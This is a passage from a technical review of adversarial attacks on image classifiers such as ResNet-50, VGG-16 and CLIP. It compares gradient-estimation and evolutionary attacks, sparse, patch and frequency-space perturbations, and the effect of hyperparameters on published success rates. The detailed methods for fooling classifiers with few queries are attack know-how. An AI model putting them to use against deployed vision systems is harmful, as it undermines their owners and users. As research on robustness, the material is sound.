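| BIM (white-box) | 0.002; 0.0% | 0.030; 48.3% | 0.037; 56.8% |
| NES | 0.004; 0.0% | 0.048; 65.5% | 0.055; 66.7% |
| SPSA | 0.003; 0.0% | 0.042; 61.1% | 0.049; 64.9% |
| NATTACK | 0.002; 0.0% | 0.030; 48.6% | 0.037; 55.8% |

On the undefended network, every iterative attack reduces accuracy to zero at 8/255, so the attacks differ only in their median perturbation size. On the PGD-trained network, success rates differ at 8/255, with BIM succeeding on 45% of the correctly classified images and NES on 25%.

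The table also shows that a model's training can matter more than the attacker's access. NES makes the undefended network misclassify every image at 8/255 without access to the gradient, while BIM uses the gradient and still leaves the PGD-trained network with 48.3% accuracy.

NES needs 1.6 times the perturbation of BIM on the PGD-trained network and 1.5 times on the TRADES one. On the undefended network the ratio is about 2, but the medians are so small that the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3. The formula gives a ratio of 1.14 for an attack that pools all its queries perfectly, with 10,000 antithetic pairs and an image of 3,072 values. The ratios of 1.6 and 1.5 correspond to pooling only a fifth to a quarter of the queries. Some loss is expected because the gradient changes as the attack changes the image.

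NATTACK shows no gap. This is consistent with the formula, because 10,000 directions are more than three times the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker could in principle reconstruct a constant gradient exactly. CIFAR-10 is therefore an easy test of the formula. The predicted factor of 5.6 applies to images with far more values than the attacker has queries. The benchmark presents its ImageNet results as curves, without a matching list of median perturbation sizes.

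### Where the linear estimate breaks down

The curvature of the loss can affect the required perturbation size more than how closely an attack follows the gradient. FGSM uses the exact gradient, so its first step is perfectly aligned, but it needs a median ε of 0.005 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. NES needs only 0.004, using a less accurate gradient estimate and many steps. On the two adversarially trained networks, FGSM needs a smaller ε than NES, which would make sense if their loss is closer to linear within the relevant range.

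The formula also doesn't account for how a strategy adapts. It depends only on the number of directions and the number of values to search, which were almost the same for all three of Qiu and colleagues' strategies. Yet NES needed about four times the budget of CMA-ES for equal success. The formula describes what ideal averaging of random directions would achieve. A real attack can do much worse if it wastes queries, and it can do better if it doesn't rely on averaging.

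The success of random starts is even harder to explain with a linear loss. If the loss were linear and there were only one rival class, a random pattern would be as likely to help the true class as to hurt it, so one draw couldn't fool the model on more than half of the images, however large ε is. This limit is looser on ImageNet, which has 999 rival classes. Still, when the first pattern fools a network on half of the images or more, the more likely explanation is that coarse, strong patterns damage the picture in a general way that the gradient at the original image doesn't describe.

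The effect of random noise depends on how coarse it is. In the linear model, a random pattern of 7×7 tiles moves the loss 7a times as much as independent pixel noise of the same amplitude, or 3.5 times if a is 0.5. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, added uniform pixel noise with an amplitude of 16/255 (about 0.063) to images for CLIP, a family of models that classify a picture by comparing it with text descriptions. The noise had very little effect, although its amplitude was larger than the 0.05 at which random tiles often fooled ResNet-50. CLIP and ResNet-50 are also different models, so coarseness may not explain the whole difference.

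Inkawhich and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, computing perturbations on two CLIP models and applying them to one of those two and to two other models. Against the model that had supplied gradients, a perturbation about half as large was often as effective as a transferred attack at 16/255.

That factor of two holds for closely related models. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, perturbations that BIM computed on the TRADES network needed a median ε of 0.049 to fool the undefended network, about 25 times the 0.002 that BIM needed with direct access. Transfer to robust models can fail almost completely. In *RobustBlack* (2024), AutoAttack succeeds on 26% to 28% of images for four robust classifiers, while a momentum attack run on substitute models succeeds on fewer than 1%.

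### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate at a fixed perturbation budget ε doesn't show how much of that budget the attack needed. For attacks with no budget, the success rate is almost uninformative, because an attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore advises reporting the size of the perturbation for these attacks.

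Attacks with the same success rate can make changes of very different sizes. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019), a label-only CMA-ES attack succeeded on all 100 CIFAR-10 images tested, with an average change of 1.02% of the pixel range. A second version, which could only darken each colour channel as a whole, also always succeeded, but with an average change of 17%. In the first version, the average ranged from 0.38% for birds to 3.98% for frogs.

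The success rate also hides severity, because it counts every successful attack equally. Under the linear model, if an attack on an image first succeeds at ε* = 0.002, using the full budget of 8/255 shifts the margin nearly 16 times as far as necessary. A classifier would then score a wrong label well above the true one, whereas a budget just above ε* would produce a near tie.

Access to the gradient can therefore remain an advantage even when white-box and black-box attacks succeed equally often. Both succeed if the allowed perturbation is large enough, but in the linear model the black-box attack still raises the loss only ρ times as much as the white-box attack, which is less than a fifth as much when ρ = 0.18. Real losses curve and level off, so this example illustrates the difference but does not predict its size.

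Inkawhich and colleagues' measurements are relevant here because their attack continues past the first error, pushing the model's internal description of the image as far as it can from the original. They report the remaining accuracy and how many attacked images a detector would reject as unlike anything in the task, with the detector set to accept 95% of clean images. The figures below are for white-box attacks at 16/255 on four CLIP models. Food101 is a set of food photographs, and ImageNet-100 is a selection of 100 ImageNet classes.

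| Model | Food101: accuracy; rejected | ImageNet-100: accuracy; rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.0%; 76.9% | 0.5%; 51.0% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.0%; 90.6% | 0.4%; 50.4% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 0.0%; 96.7% | 1.4%; 80.6% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.0%; 98.9% | 1.3%; 85.3% |

On Food101, accuracy is zero for all four models, but the rejection rate varies by 22 percentage points. On ImageNet-100, the LAION models keep slightly more accuracy than the others, but the detector rejects far more of their images, so which models are most affected depends on the measure. Rejection is only one possible measure of severity, and it depends on the detector as well as the attack.

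An evolution strategy that stops at the first wrong label can't provide such figures, and it doesn't find the smallest perturbation. Qiu and colleagues draw their starting values from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and clip the perturbation to ±ε. If those values are on the same scale as ε, about 96% of them exceed the limit at ε = 0.05, so an attack that succeeds on its first query has already changed nearly every pixel by the full amount. The wrong label may win by only a small margin, and the perturbation may be far larger than necessary.

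Measuring severity at a given ε means continuing the search after the first error and reporting the highest loss it finds for every image. At ε = 0.05, CMA-ES averaged 294 queries per image on ResNet-50 because it could stop at the first error. Running every attack to the limit of 10,000 queries would take 34 times as many.

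## What changes when the perturbation is confined to part of the image?

An attack can search for fewer values without changing fewer pixels. For example, an attack that uses a grid of tiles has fewer values to find but can still change every pixel. A one-pixel attack leaves the other 50,175 pixels of a 224×224 image unchanged. Roith and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers in four search spaces that illustrate this difference.

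| Search space | Numbers to find | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 50×50 grid of tiles | 7,500 | all |
| 28×28 lowest frequencies | 2,352 | all |
| 50 squares | 150 | nearly all |
| One pixel | 5 | 1 |

The one-pixel attack has the fewest values to optimize and by far the lowest success rate. A small search space is therefore not always easy to search, and success depends heavily on whether the attacker knows which pixels to change.

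### How a gradient shows where to act

A white-box attacker can use the loss gradient w to choose which pixel values to change. Suppose the attack may change only k values, each by a. In the linear approximation, changing value i in the right direction raises the loss by a|wᵢ|, so the best choice is the k values with the largest |wᵢ|. One forward and one backward pass are enough to find these values and the direction in which to change each one.

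A map of these magnitudes is a saliency map. A saliency attack changes the highest-ranked pixels, recomputes the gradient and repeats, because a large change to one pixel alters the gradient at the others. Sparse versions of PGD take a gradient step across the whole image, keep the changes to k pixels and reset the rest, so a pixel reset at one step can change again later. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack instead starts with a perturbation of the whole image, uses the gradient to find the pixel that contributes least, fixes that pixel at its original value and repeats until the attack fails.

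A patch is a connected region, often a square, in which the attacker may change pixels as far as the scale allows. The white-box attack is PGD with a mask M that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside:

δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ + α·M∘sign(∇L(x + δₖ))).

The projection Π now only keeps pixel values valid. A 50×50 patch fits into a 224×224 image in 30,625 positions, and the attacker can rank them all with a single gradient by summing its magnitudes inside each window. Changes this large go well beyond the linear approximation, so the ranking is only a guide to which positions to try first.

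An evolution strategy has no such ranking. It must fix the position of the perturbed region in advance, choose it at random or include it among the variables it optimizes.

### Attacks on one pixel

Roith and colleagues searched over the pixel's position as well as its colour. They described the pixel by three colour values and two coordinates between 0 and 1. They multiplied each coordinate by 224 and rounded down to get a row or column. Each method made untargeted attacks on 1,000 images, with up to 10,000 queries per image on Inception v3 and VGG-16 and up to 40,000 on AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier.

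| Method | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Consensus hopping | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| (1+1)-ES, Cauchy | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| CBO | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |

NES does badly here, although it failed on only 0.1% of VGG-16 images when it searched 7,500 tile values. The rounding step may explain this. Moving the coordinates within one pixel doesn't change the image, so the loss jumps at pixel edges and its derivative with respect to position is zero everywhere else.

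NES smooths the loss, so it can estimate a slope across a jump, but only within a distance of about σ. A pixel is 1/224, or 0.0045, wide in these coordinates, and Roith and colleagues used σ = 0.001. On average, about a third of the trial points land in a neighbouring pixel and almost none land farther away. The rest stay in the same pixel and give no information about position. NES starts with a step size of 0.1, so it could move the pixel by up to 22 rows or columns after comparing it only with its immediate neighbours.

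The loss is just as flat with respect to position for a white-box attacker, but the attacker doesn't need the position derivative. A single gradient with respect to colour gives the effect of a small colour change at each position, so the attacker can compare positions without moving between them.

A larger search width would let NES compare more distant pixels, but it might not help much. Roith and colleagues observe that the one-pixel loss has only weak structure, so the loss at distant pixels gives little information about where a good position is. The two best methods, CBO and differential evolution, can jump across the image because their steps grow with the spread of their candidates. The (1+1)-ES succeeded on fewer images than either, but its successes on VGG-16 took only 30 queries on average, so here too it tends either to succeed very quickly or to fail.

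An attacker with enough time could even search exhaustively. If each colour value is limited to its minimum or maximum, each of the 50,176 pixels has eight possible colours, giving 401,408 candidates. A budget of 10,000 queries covers only 2.5% of them, so 11.1% is a lower bound on the share of images in which changing a single pixel can change VGG-16's label.

A successful attack may also cause only a mild error. In a two-pixel example from Roith and colleagues, the classifier gave "cup" a probability of only 27.1% before the attack and "consommé" 37.3% after it. They note that this is not an extreme error, though it counts as a full success. In their tests on AlexNet, the success rate also rose with the number of pixels the attack could change.

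### EvoBA and a few random pixels

A different strategy is not to search for positions at all. Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021), in *EvoBA*, start with the original image as the parent. In each round, their attack

1. picks one pixel uniformly at random
2. makes G copies of the parent and gives that pixel a random colour in each
3. queries the model on every copy and stops if any has the wrong label
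4. otherwise makes the copy with the lowest true-class probability the next parent.

All the copies in a round differ at the same pixel, so comparing their scores helps choose only the pixel's colour, not its position. The best copy replaces the parent even if it scores worse than the parent, unlike in a (1+1)-ES. The perturbation grows by about one pixel per round, so the number of changed pixels is roughly the number of queries divided by G.

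The attacks below were untargeted, and all succeeded. The paper counts changed colour values, so the pixel counts for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are its counts divided by three.

| Dataset | Copies per round (G) | Mean queries | Mean pixels changed | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 301 | 29 | 3.7% |
| MNIST | 40 | 894 | 22 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 179 | 6 | 0.6% |
| ImageNet | 15 | 1,242 | 82 | 0.16% |
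| ImageNet | 20 | 1,413 | 70 | 0.14% |

Trying more colours at each pixel reduces the number of pixels changed but takes more queries. On MNIST, quadrupling G cut the area by a quarter and tripled the queries. The 100% success rate on ImageNet is less certain than the one on CIFAR-10 because it comes from only 50 images, tested on ResNet-50, compared with 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

The individual changes are large. On ImageNet with G = 15, the mean ℓ2 size was 6.09 over about 247 changed values, so a typical change was 0.39 of the range, or about 100 grey levels. The ℓ∞ attacks in earlier sections often limited each change to 0.05.

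Ilie and colleagues also ran SimBA, which changes one colour value at a time by a fixed amount and keeps the change if it helps the attack. On CIFAR-10, SimBA altered 99 values on average and EvoBA altered 18, but their perturbations had nearly the same ℓ2 size (1.73 and 1.82), so EvoBA's individual changes were larger on average.

Choosing positions at random works partly because undefended classifiers have many vulnerable pixels. As a control, Ilie and colleagues recoloured random sets of pixels without any selection. This fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 69.5% of images but changed about 32 pixels on average, compared with six for EvoBA.

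### Square Attack

Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, perturbs the whole image but updates one square at a time. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, each shifting the colours up or down by the full ε. In each round it picks a random square, gives each colour channel in it a new shift of +ε or −ε, and queries the model once. It keeps the change only if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds, so later rounds make finer changes.

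Every candidate therefore uses the whole ℓ∞ budget, as an FGSM step does. The perturbation covers the entire image, so its ℓ0 norm is as far as possible from that of a one-pixel attack. The attack uses squares as units of search, and Roith and colleagues attribute its strength to convolutional networks being especially vulnerable to square-shaped changes.

To run their own optimisers on squares, they replaced this open-ended procedure with a fixed list of numbers: a side length and two coordinates for each of 50 squares. They chose the colours at random and kept them fixed. At ε = 0.05, the untargeted attacks had the following failure rates and, for ResNet-50, mean query counts over successful attacks.

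| Method | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Queries, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 29.6% | 17.2% | 14.9% | 2,700 |
| Consensus hopping | 31.5% | 18.1% | 17.7% | 2,808 |
| CBO | 20.9% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 293 |
| CBO, new random squares | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73 |

On ResNet-50, NES failed on 17.2% of images when it searched over 150 numbers describing the squares, but on only 0.2% when it searched over 7,500 tile values. Changing a tile value changes the image smoothly, but the edges of a square move in whole pixels, so small changes to the numbers can leave the loss flat, as in the one-pixel attack. The fixed list of squares also limits the perturbations the search can produce, because their colours never change. A square of −ε laid over a stripe of +ε can cancel it and leave the budget there unused, whereas Square Attack overwrites the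 stripe.

The starting pattern of stripes and squares accounts for many of the successes. On VGG-16, NES needed a median of one query, so the pattern alone fooled the network on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

CBO improved greatly when Roith and colleagues dropped the list, made each particle a whole image and replaced the Gaussian noise with new random squares. The remaining gap to Square Attack is small, and differences in images or code could explain some of it, because the team took Square Attack's figures from its original paper. In this setting, the kind of change a method tries matters more than how it combines the results.

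In 50 attacks on Inception v3, particles that drifted towards the consensus needed fewer queries than particles that moved independently. But averaging several squares produces fainter squares that no longer reach ±ε, so the method works better when the best particle dominates the average.

### Evolving transparent shapes

*Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) searches over the colours and transparency of shapes as well as their positions. Its method comes from evolutionary art, in which a program reproduces a picture by layering simple shapes. A circle takes seven numbers (two for the centre, one for the radius, three for colour and one for transparency), a rectangle eight and a triangle ten. In each round, the attack alters one shape or the order in which the shapes overlap, and keeps the result if it scores better. It then clips the total change to ±0.05.

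They made targeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks, trying every possible wrong class for each of 100 images, with at most 10,000 queries. They also ran the original one-pixel attack, which uses differential evolution, and versions with three and five pixels. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the three networks.

| Perturbation | Numbers to find | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
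| One pixel, any change | 5 | 4.1–9.6% |
| Three pixels, any change | 15 | 10.7–24.9% |
| Five pixels, any change | 25 | 13.3–26.7% |
| Five rectangles, at most 0.05 | 40 | 74.6–82.7% |
| 35 triangles, at most 0.05 | 350 | 90.0–95.8% |
| 100 circles, at most 0.05 | 700 | 94.3–99.0% |

In this comparison, faint changes over a large area clearly work better than strong changes to a few pixels. Describing five rectangles takes only 15 more numbers than describing five pixels, yet the rectangle attacks succeed about three to six times as often. The optimisers also differ, but such a large advantage probably comes mostly from the larger area.

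The paper lists an average ℓ∞ size of 0.0007 for the one-pixel attack. This makes sense as an average over the whole image, which would mean the attacked pixel changed by about 70% of the range. It can't be the largest change to any value, which is what ℓ∞ normally measures, because it is less than one grey level.

Because circles succeeded, Williams and Li conclude that noise in local patches exploits the networks best. The evidence is weak because they capped circles at a radius of about five pixels but did not limit the size of the other shapes. With five shapes instead of 35 or 100, circles did worst, at 54.4% to 58.6%. Many small shapes seem to be needed to cover enough of the image.

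### Searching in frequency space

The discrete cosine transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine detail. Roith and colleagues restricted the search to the lowest frequencies, so each number it adjusted changed a smooth pattern across the whole image. They allowed a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 3, equivalent to shifting every value in the image by about two grey levels. The methods ranked very differently by untargeted success rate on ImageNet than they did in the one-pixel attack.

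| Method | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 68.7% | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| Consensus hopping | 68.1% | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| CBO | 19.6% | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| CBO, one frequency at a time | 59.1% | 77.0% | 84.4% |

NES went from failing almost everywhere to clearly outperforming CBO. The loss now changes smoothly with each number, and many small improvements in different frequencies can add up. CBO's ability to jump is of little use here. CBO did much better when its noise changed one frequency at a time, as the frequency version of SimBA does. The budget also changed from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, so the smoother loss may not be the only reason for the reversal.

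SimBA's success rate on Inception v3 is uncertain. Roith and colleagues quote a published rate of 97.8% with an average perturbation of 3.1, but when they ran SimBA's code they got 86.9% and 4.6. Even the lower rate is higher than NES's, though SimBA's perturbation was larger than NES could use. On CIFAR-10, where the task is easier, NES succeeded on every image, while CBO succeeded on 99.8% with about 40% fewer queries.

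### What small regions of an attacked image can do

All these attacks set their region or pattern before the search ends. To study locality, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022) instead attacked the whole image and then cut up the result. In *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, they used an evolutionary algorithm and the white-box attack BIM on ten ImageNet networks.

Both attacks were targeted and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The evolutionary algorithm starts with copies of the original image, then mutates and recombines them to raise the target class's probability. Chitic and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.999, far higher than is necessary to change the label. In 1,000 attempts each, BIM reached this threshold 549 times in five steps, and the evolutionary algorithm reached it 716 times but could take up to 103,000 generations. The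 comparison uses the images that each attack produced in the 437 cases where both succeeded.

BIM changes every pixel, mostly by small amounts, and concentrates on low frequencies. The evolutionary algorithm's perturbation is close to white noise, with all frequencies about equally strong, and leaves 9.3% of the values unchanged. This fits a search whose steps are mostly random. When Chitic and colleagues filtered out bands of frequencies, the low ones mattered most to both attacks. BIM's images typically still reached the target class with only the lower part of the spectrum, while the evolutionary algorithm's images needed almost all of it.

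They next pasted one square at a time from each attacked image into the same place in the original. Nearly every square raised the target class's probability, even at 16×16 pixels, and squares in and around the object had the largest effect. But no single square made the target class the top prediction, even at 112×112 pixels, a quarter of the image.

Finally, they cut the whole attacked image into squares and shuffled them. This keeps all the perturbation but destroys any pattern larger than one square. The table gives the share of images that received each label.

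| Size of squares | Original: true class | Evolutionary: true class | Evolutionary: target | BIM: true class | BIM: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 18.0% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| 56×56 | 67.6% | 39.3% | 0.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |
| 112×112 | 88.4% | 62.3% | 4.5% | 22.3% | 41.8% |

Chitic and colleagues conclude that features of the target class build up significantly only in regions of 56×56 pixels or more. This holds mainly for BIM, since the evolutionary images almost never reached the target class at that size. The networks also recognised only 18% of the unattacked images after shuffling at 32×32, so a lack of target features at that size may reflect how the networks process any image as much as it reflects the attack.

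BIM's perturbation also carried over slightly better to other networks. When the researchers showed each attacked image to the nine networks it was not made for, BIM's images produced the target class in 5.4% of trials and another wrong class in 3.2%. The evolutionary images never produced the target class and produced another wrong class in 5.5% of trials. At 56×56, shuffling strengthened the perturbation's effect on other networks in about 60% to 65% of cases, which suggests that its small-scale patterns are less specific to one network than the whole perturbation is.

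Inside the attacked networks, however, the two perturbations worked similarly. In the layer before the output, both mainly raised the activation of units that support the target class and units that count against the original one. In most of the networks, they barely lowered the activation of units that support the original class. On ResNet-50, the average activation of target-supporting units rose by 0.30 under the evolutionary attack and 0.32 under BIM, while that of units supporting the original class fell by 0.02 and 0.05.

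These experiments don't rule out fooling a network with a patch. The pasted squares stayed within the 8/255 limit and came from attacks that relied on the rest of the image. An attacker who designs a patch from the start can use the full range of pixel values inside it.

### Trading area for amplitude

The linear model gives an idea of how much larger the changes must be. Suppose an attack on the whole image succeeds when it changes every value by ε. If it may change only a share q of the values, it must divide ε by the share of ‖w‖₁ that comes from those values. For values at random positions, that share is about q. For the values with the largest gradient entries in absolute value, it is exp(−t²/2) if the entries are Gaussian, where t is the threshold that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds in absolute value with probability q.

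| Share of values changed | Increase, largest gradient entries | Increase, random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 28 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 224 times | 1,000 times |

On the undefended CIFAR-10 network from the previous section, BIM needed a median ε of 0.002. Changing only 1% of the values would take an amplitude of about 0.06 at positions chosen with the gradient and 0.2 at random positions. At 0.1%, the white-box attack would need about 0.45, while random positions would need 2, which is impossible because it is twice the whole range. Even the figures in the right-hand column hold only if the attacker knows the correct direction for every value. The white-box attack's advantage is probably larger with real gradients, because the most effective regions cluster around the object.

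EvoBA is more effective than this model predicts. On ImageNet, it changed 0.16% of the values, at random positions, by a typical amount of 0.39. According to the formula, even if every change were in the right direction, the effect should be no greater than that of changing every value by about 0.0006, a sixth of a grey level. Yet the attack fooled ResNet-50 on all 50 images. Strong changes to isolated pixels apparently do more damage than the gradient at the original image predicts, so confining the perturbation weakens both families of attack less than the table suggests.

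Confining the perturbation still seems to hinder an evolution strategy more than a white-box attack. Both need a larger amplitude when confined, but a white-box attack can rank positions using the gradient it already computes, while an evolution strategy must either use queries to find positions or accept random ones and change more pixels. Kfir and colleagues' attack on movable boxes is consistent with this, since CMA-ES made much larger changes there than a search with a learned gradient.

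None of these experiments runs a white-box sparse attack and an evolution strategy on the same network with the same pixel limit, so we don't know how much more the restriction hinders the black-box attacker than the white-box one. The difference should be largest for one or a few pixels, where most positions are useless, and smaller for a patch in a fixed place, where neither attacker has to search for a position. Restricting the changes to squares or tiles spread over the whole image helps the black-box attacker, who has fewer useless changes to try and can still alter the entire area.

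## How much do the results depend on hyperparameters and on how they are counted?

An attack's results depend on its search space and its hyperparameters (the settings the experimenter chooses in advance). Hyperparameters have a large effect on NES. The table below compares untargeted NES attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, all with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the median number of queries where the source reports one. The last column comes from Wang (2022), *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*.

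| Classifier | Qiu and colleagues | Roith and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 13.1%; 71 | 1.6%; 1,072 | 13.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.2%; 19 | 0.2%; 715 | 8.7% |
| VGG-16 | 5.1%; 3 | 0.1%; 154 | 6.5% |

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry had earlier found a failure rate of 22.2% on Inception v3, so published failure rates for the same method and architecture differ by a factor of 14. Chance can't explain a gap this large, because with 1,000 images a true failure rate of 10% would usually produce a result between 8% and 12%.

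Roith and colleagues note in their Remark 3.1 that Qiu and colleagues obtained different results for NES and CMA-ES. They write that they cannot identify the differences in set-up and that comparing the two sets of values is not meaningful. Both papers set the query limit at 10,000, so the limit is not one of those differences.

Neither version of NES is weaker on both failure rate and query count. On ResNet-50, the NES of Qiu and colleagues fails about 50 times as often as the other version, but it breaks half of the images within 19 queries, while the other needs 715.

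### The settings

Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced the attack, list the following hyperparameters. The last four apply only when the model hides some of its scores.

| Setting | Value | Used when the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Search width σ | 0.001 | anything |
| Population | 50 | anything |
| Perturbation budget ε | 0.05 | anything |
| Step size | 0.01 | anything |
| Initial distance from the original image | 0.5 | top class and its score |
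| Amount by which that distance shrinks | 0.001 | top class and its score |
| Noisy copies per score | 50 | labels only |
| Largest change in a noisy copy | 0.001 | labels only |

The two later papers depart from this list in different ways.

| Setting | Qiu and colleagues | Roith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 | 50, in mirrored pairs |
| Search width σ | 1 | 0.001 |
| Step size | 0.05 | 0.1 at first, then smaller |
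| Starting point | Gaussian noise | original image |
| Score | cross-entropy | margin |
| Numbers to search | 3,072 | 7,500 |
| Budget enforcement | clips the perturbation | projects after every step |

Qiu and colleagues list a "step size" of 1 and a learning rate of 0.05. In evolution strategies, "step size" usually means the search width. The entry of 7,500 is based on the 50×50 grid that Roith and colleagues illustrate, because they don't state a resolution with their results.

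The step sizes are not comparable either. Ilyas and colleagues move every pixel value by 0.01. Roith and colleagues rescale the whole gradient estimate to an ℓ2 length of 1. Before momentum, a step of 0.1 spread evenly over 7,500 numbers therefore changes each by about 0.0012. They report that this rescaling worked better than the ℓ∞ version in all their experiments.

### What goes wrong when σ is too small or too large

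NES estimates a slope by comparing the loss at x + σu and x − σu. If σ is too small, rounding error hides the difference. Suppose the loss is slightly above 2 and the slope along the random direction u is about 1. With σ = 0.001, the two losses differ by about 0.002. With σ = 10⁻⁷, they should differ by about 2 × 10⁻⁷, but neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 2 are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart. The computer may then record no difference, or one that comes mostly from rounding inside the network. If a service reports its loss or score to four decimal places, σ would need to be at least about 0.00005 in this example.

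Rounding the input sets a stricter limit. A noise width of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level. If the system accepts only 8-bit images and the current image consists of whole grey levels, about 95% of the values in a noisy copy round back to their original values. At half that width, only about 13 of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 image would change. The noise in the label-only attack never exceeds 0.001, so rounding would erase it and all 50 copies would be identical.

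The output can also be flat when the model is so confident that the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 for every member of the population. The cross-entropy is then zero for all of them, and so is the estimated gradient. An attacker who sees unrounded probabilities for all the classes can avoid this by using log pᵢ − log p_y, where i is a rival class. This equals the logit difference zᵢ − z_y, which keeps changing even when pᵢ is tiny.

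When σ is large, by contrast, the estimate describes the average slope among heavily distorted images, which may have little to do with the slope at the current image. The noisy copies lie at an ℓ2 distance of about σ√d from the current image, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224×224 colour image, this distance is about 0.39 at σ = 0.001 and 19.4 at σ = 0.05. The second distance equals the ℓ2 size of the largest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 permits.

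Some smoothing can still help. In a one-dimensional example from Roith and colleagues, the smoothed gradient points past a local minimum towards the global one. The best smoothing width therefore depends on how rough the loss is.

Tajima and Ono's tuning experiment gives the clearest evidence of how much the width matters. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.001, the same difference as between the NES experiments, cut their average perturbation by a factor of about 25, but they used diagonal CMA-ES and tested only ten images.

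### Splitting 10,000 queries

In the trade-off that Ilyas and colleagues describe, an attacker who has L queries in total and uses N per gradient estimate can take L/N steps. The table applies this to a limit of 10,000 queries. It also gives the approximate cosine between each estimate and the true gradient, calculated with the formula for mirrored pairs on a 224×224 colour image.

| Queries per estimate | Steps | Cosine of each estimate |
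|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.013 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.041 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.128 |

Using ten times as many queries per step makes each gradient estimate about three times as accurate but leaves a tenth as many steps. If the gradient never changed and the attack only added up its estimates, this tradeoff would not matter, because all four rows use 5,000 random directions in total.

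But the gradient changes as the attack alters the image, and an attack with 20 steps can update its direction only 20 times. Large populations also waste queries on easy images. The median NES attack by Roith and colleagues on VGG-16 needed 154 queries, less than a third of what a single gradient estimate with a population of 500 would use.

Very small populations produce estimates so noisy that most of each step is random, and clipping the perturbation to the budget gradually erases the useful part of earlier steps. A smaller step size compensates by averaging over more estimates, so experimenters have to tune population size and step size together.

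The number of queries left limits how small the steps can be. Only slightly more than half the signs in a typical NES estimate are correct, so each pixel value moves almost at random. Without momentum, it typically moves about α√T after T steps of size α. With α = 0.01, it takes about 25 steps to move 0.05, or 1,250 queries at 50 per estimate. With α = 0.001, it takes about 2,500 steps and 125,000 queries. With these smaller steps and a limit of 10,000 queries, an attack would typically change each pixel value by about 0.014, little more than a quarter of the perturbation budget.

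With α = 0.1 and the same budget, every step carries each value all the way to one limit or the other. The perturbation then depends only on the latest estimate, and everything the attack learned before is lost. (Momentum would preserve some of it.)

Even the phrase "a population of 50" is ambiguous. In their text, Ilyas and colleagues draw 25 directions and mirror them, which takes 50 queries, but their pseudocode draws 50 directions and queries both sides of each, which takes 100. Their median of 11,550 queries favours the first reading because it is a multiple of 50 but not of 100, though a median over 1,000 images can fall halfway between two multiples of 100.

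Roith and colleagues use one extra query per step to check whether the current image already fools the model. Each step therefore takes 51 queries, so 10,000 queries allow 196 steps instead of 200. Their median of 715 queries on ResNet-50 corresponds to 14 steps and one further check.

### Three ways to enforce the budget

Roith and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep a perturbation within ε: clipping only the perturbation that the attack sends to the model, projecting the search point itself after every step, and using the tanh formula.

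Clipping only the query leaves flat regions outside the budget. If a search value has drifted to 0.20 and the limit is 0.05, moving it back to 0.19 doesn't change the image. With steps of 0.01, the search needs 15 steps in the right direction before the image starts to change, and the scores don't indicate that direction. Projection prevents this drift by keeping the value at 0.05.

Hyperparameter choices have modest measured effects when the attack is otherwise sound, as in the diagonal CMA-ES attacks on CIFAR-10. Roith and colleagues noticed only minor differences between projection and tanh in their ℓ∞ attacks.

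Clipping probably matters more in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues because nearly all their starting values lie outside the limit, unless they rescale the values first. A small change to a value outside the limit usually has no effect on the image, which may explain why their (1+1)-ES either succeeded almost at once or failed. After a run of failures, the one-fifth rule reduces the step size, and smaller steps change even fewer values in the image.

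### What probably causes the NES gap

Search resolution probably isn't the cause. Qiu and colleagues used the coarser grid, which should make a gradient estimate more accurate as long as coarse patterns are still effective. Coarse patterns evidently are effective, since CMA-ES succeeded on 99.9% of ResNet-50 images with the same grid, loss and clipping. So successful perturbations existed for nearly every image, but NES didn't find them.

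That result points to the settings specific to NES. With a population of one, the attack has no second score to compare with the first. The basic NES formula multiplies the score by the random direction to get the update. Because cross-entropy is never negative, the search always moves in the direction it tried, whether or not that helped, and the score affects only the length of the step. Qiu and colleagues don't describe how their implementation turns one score into a step, so it may handle this differently.

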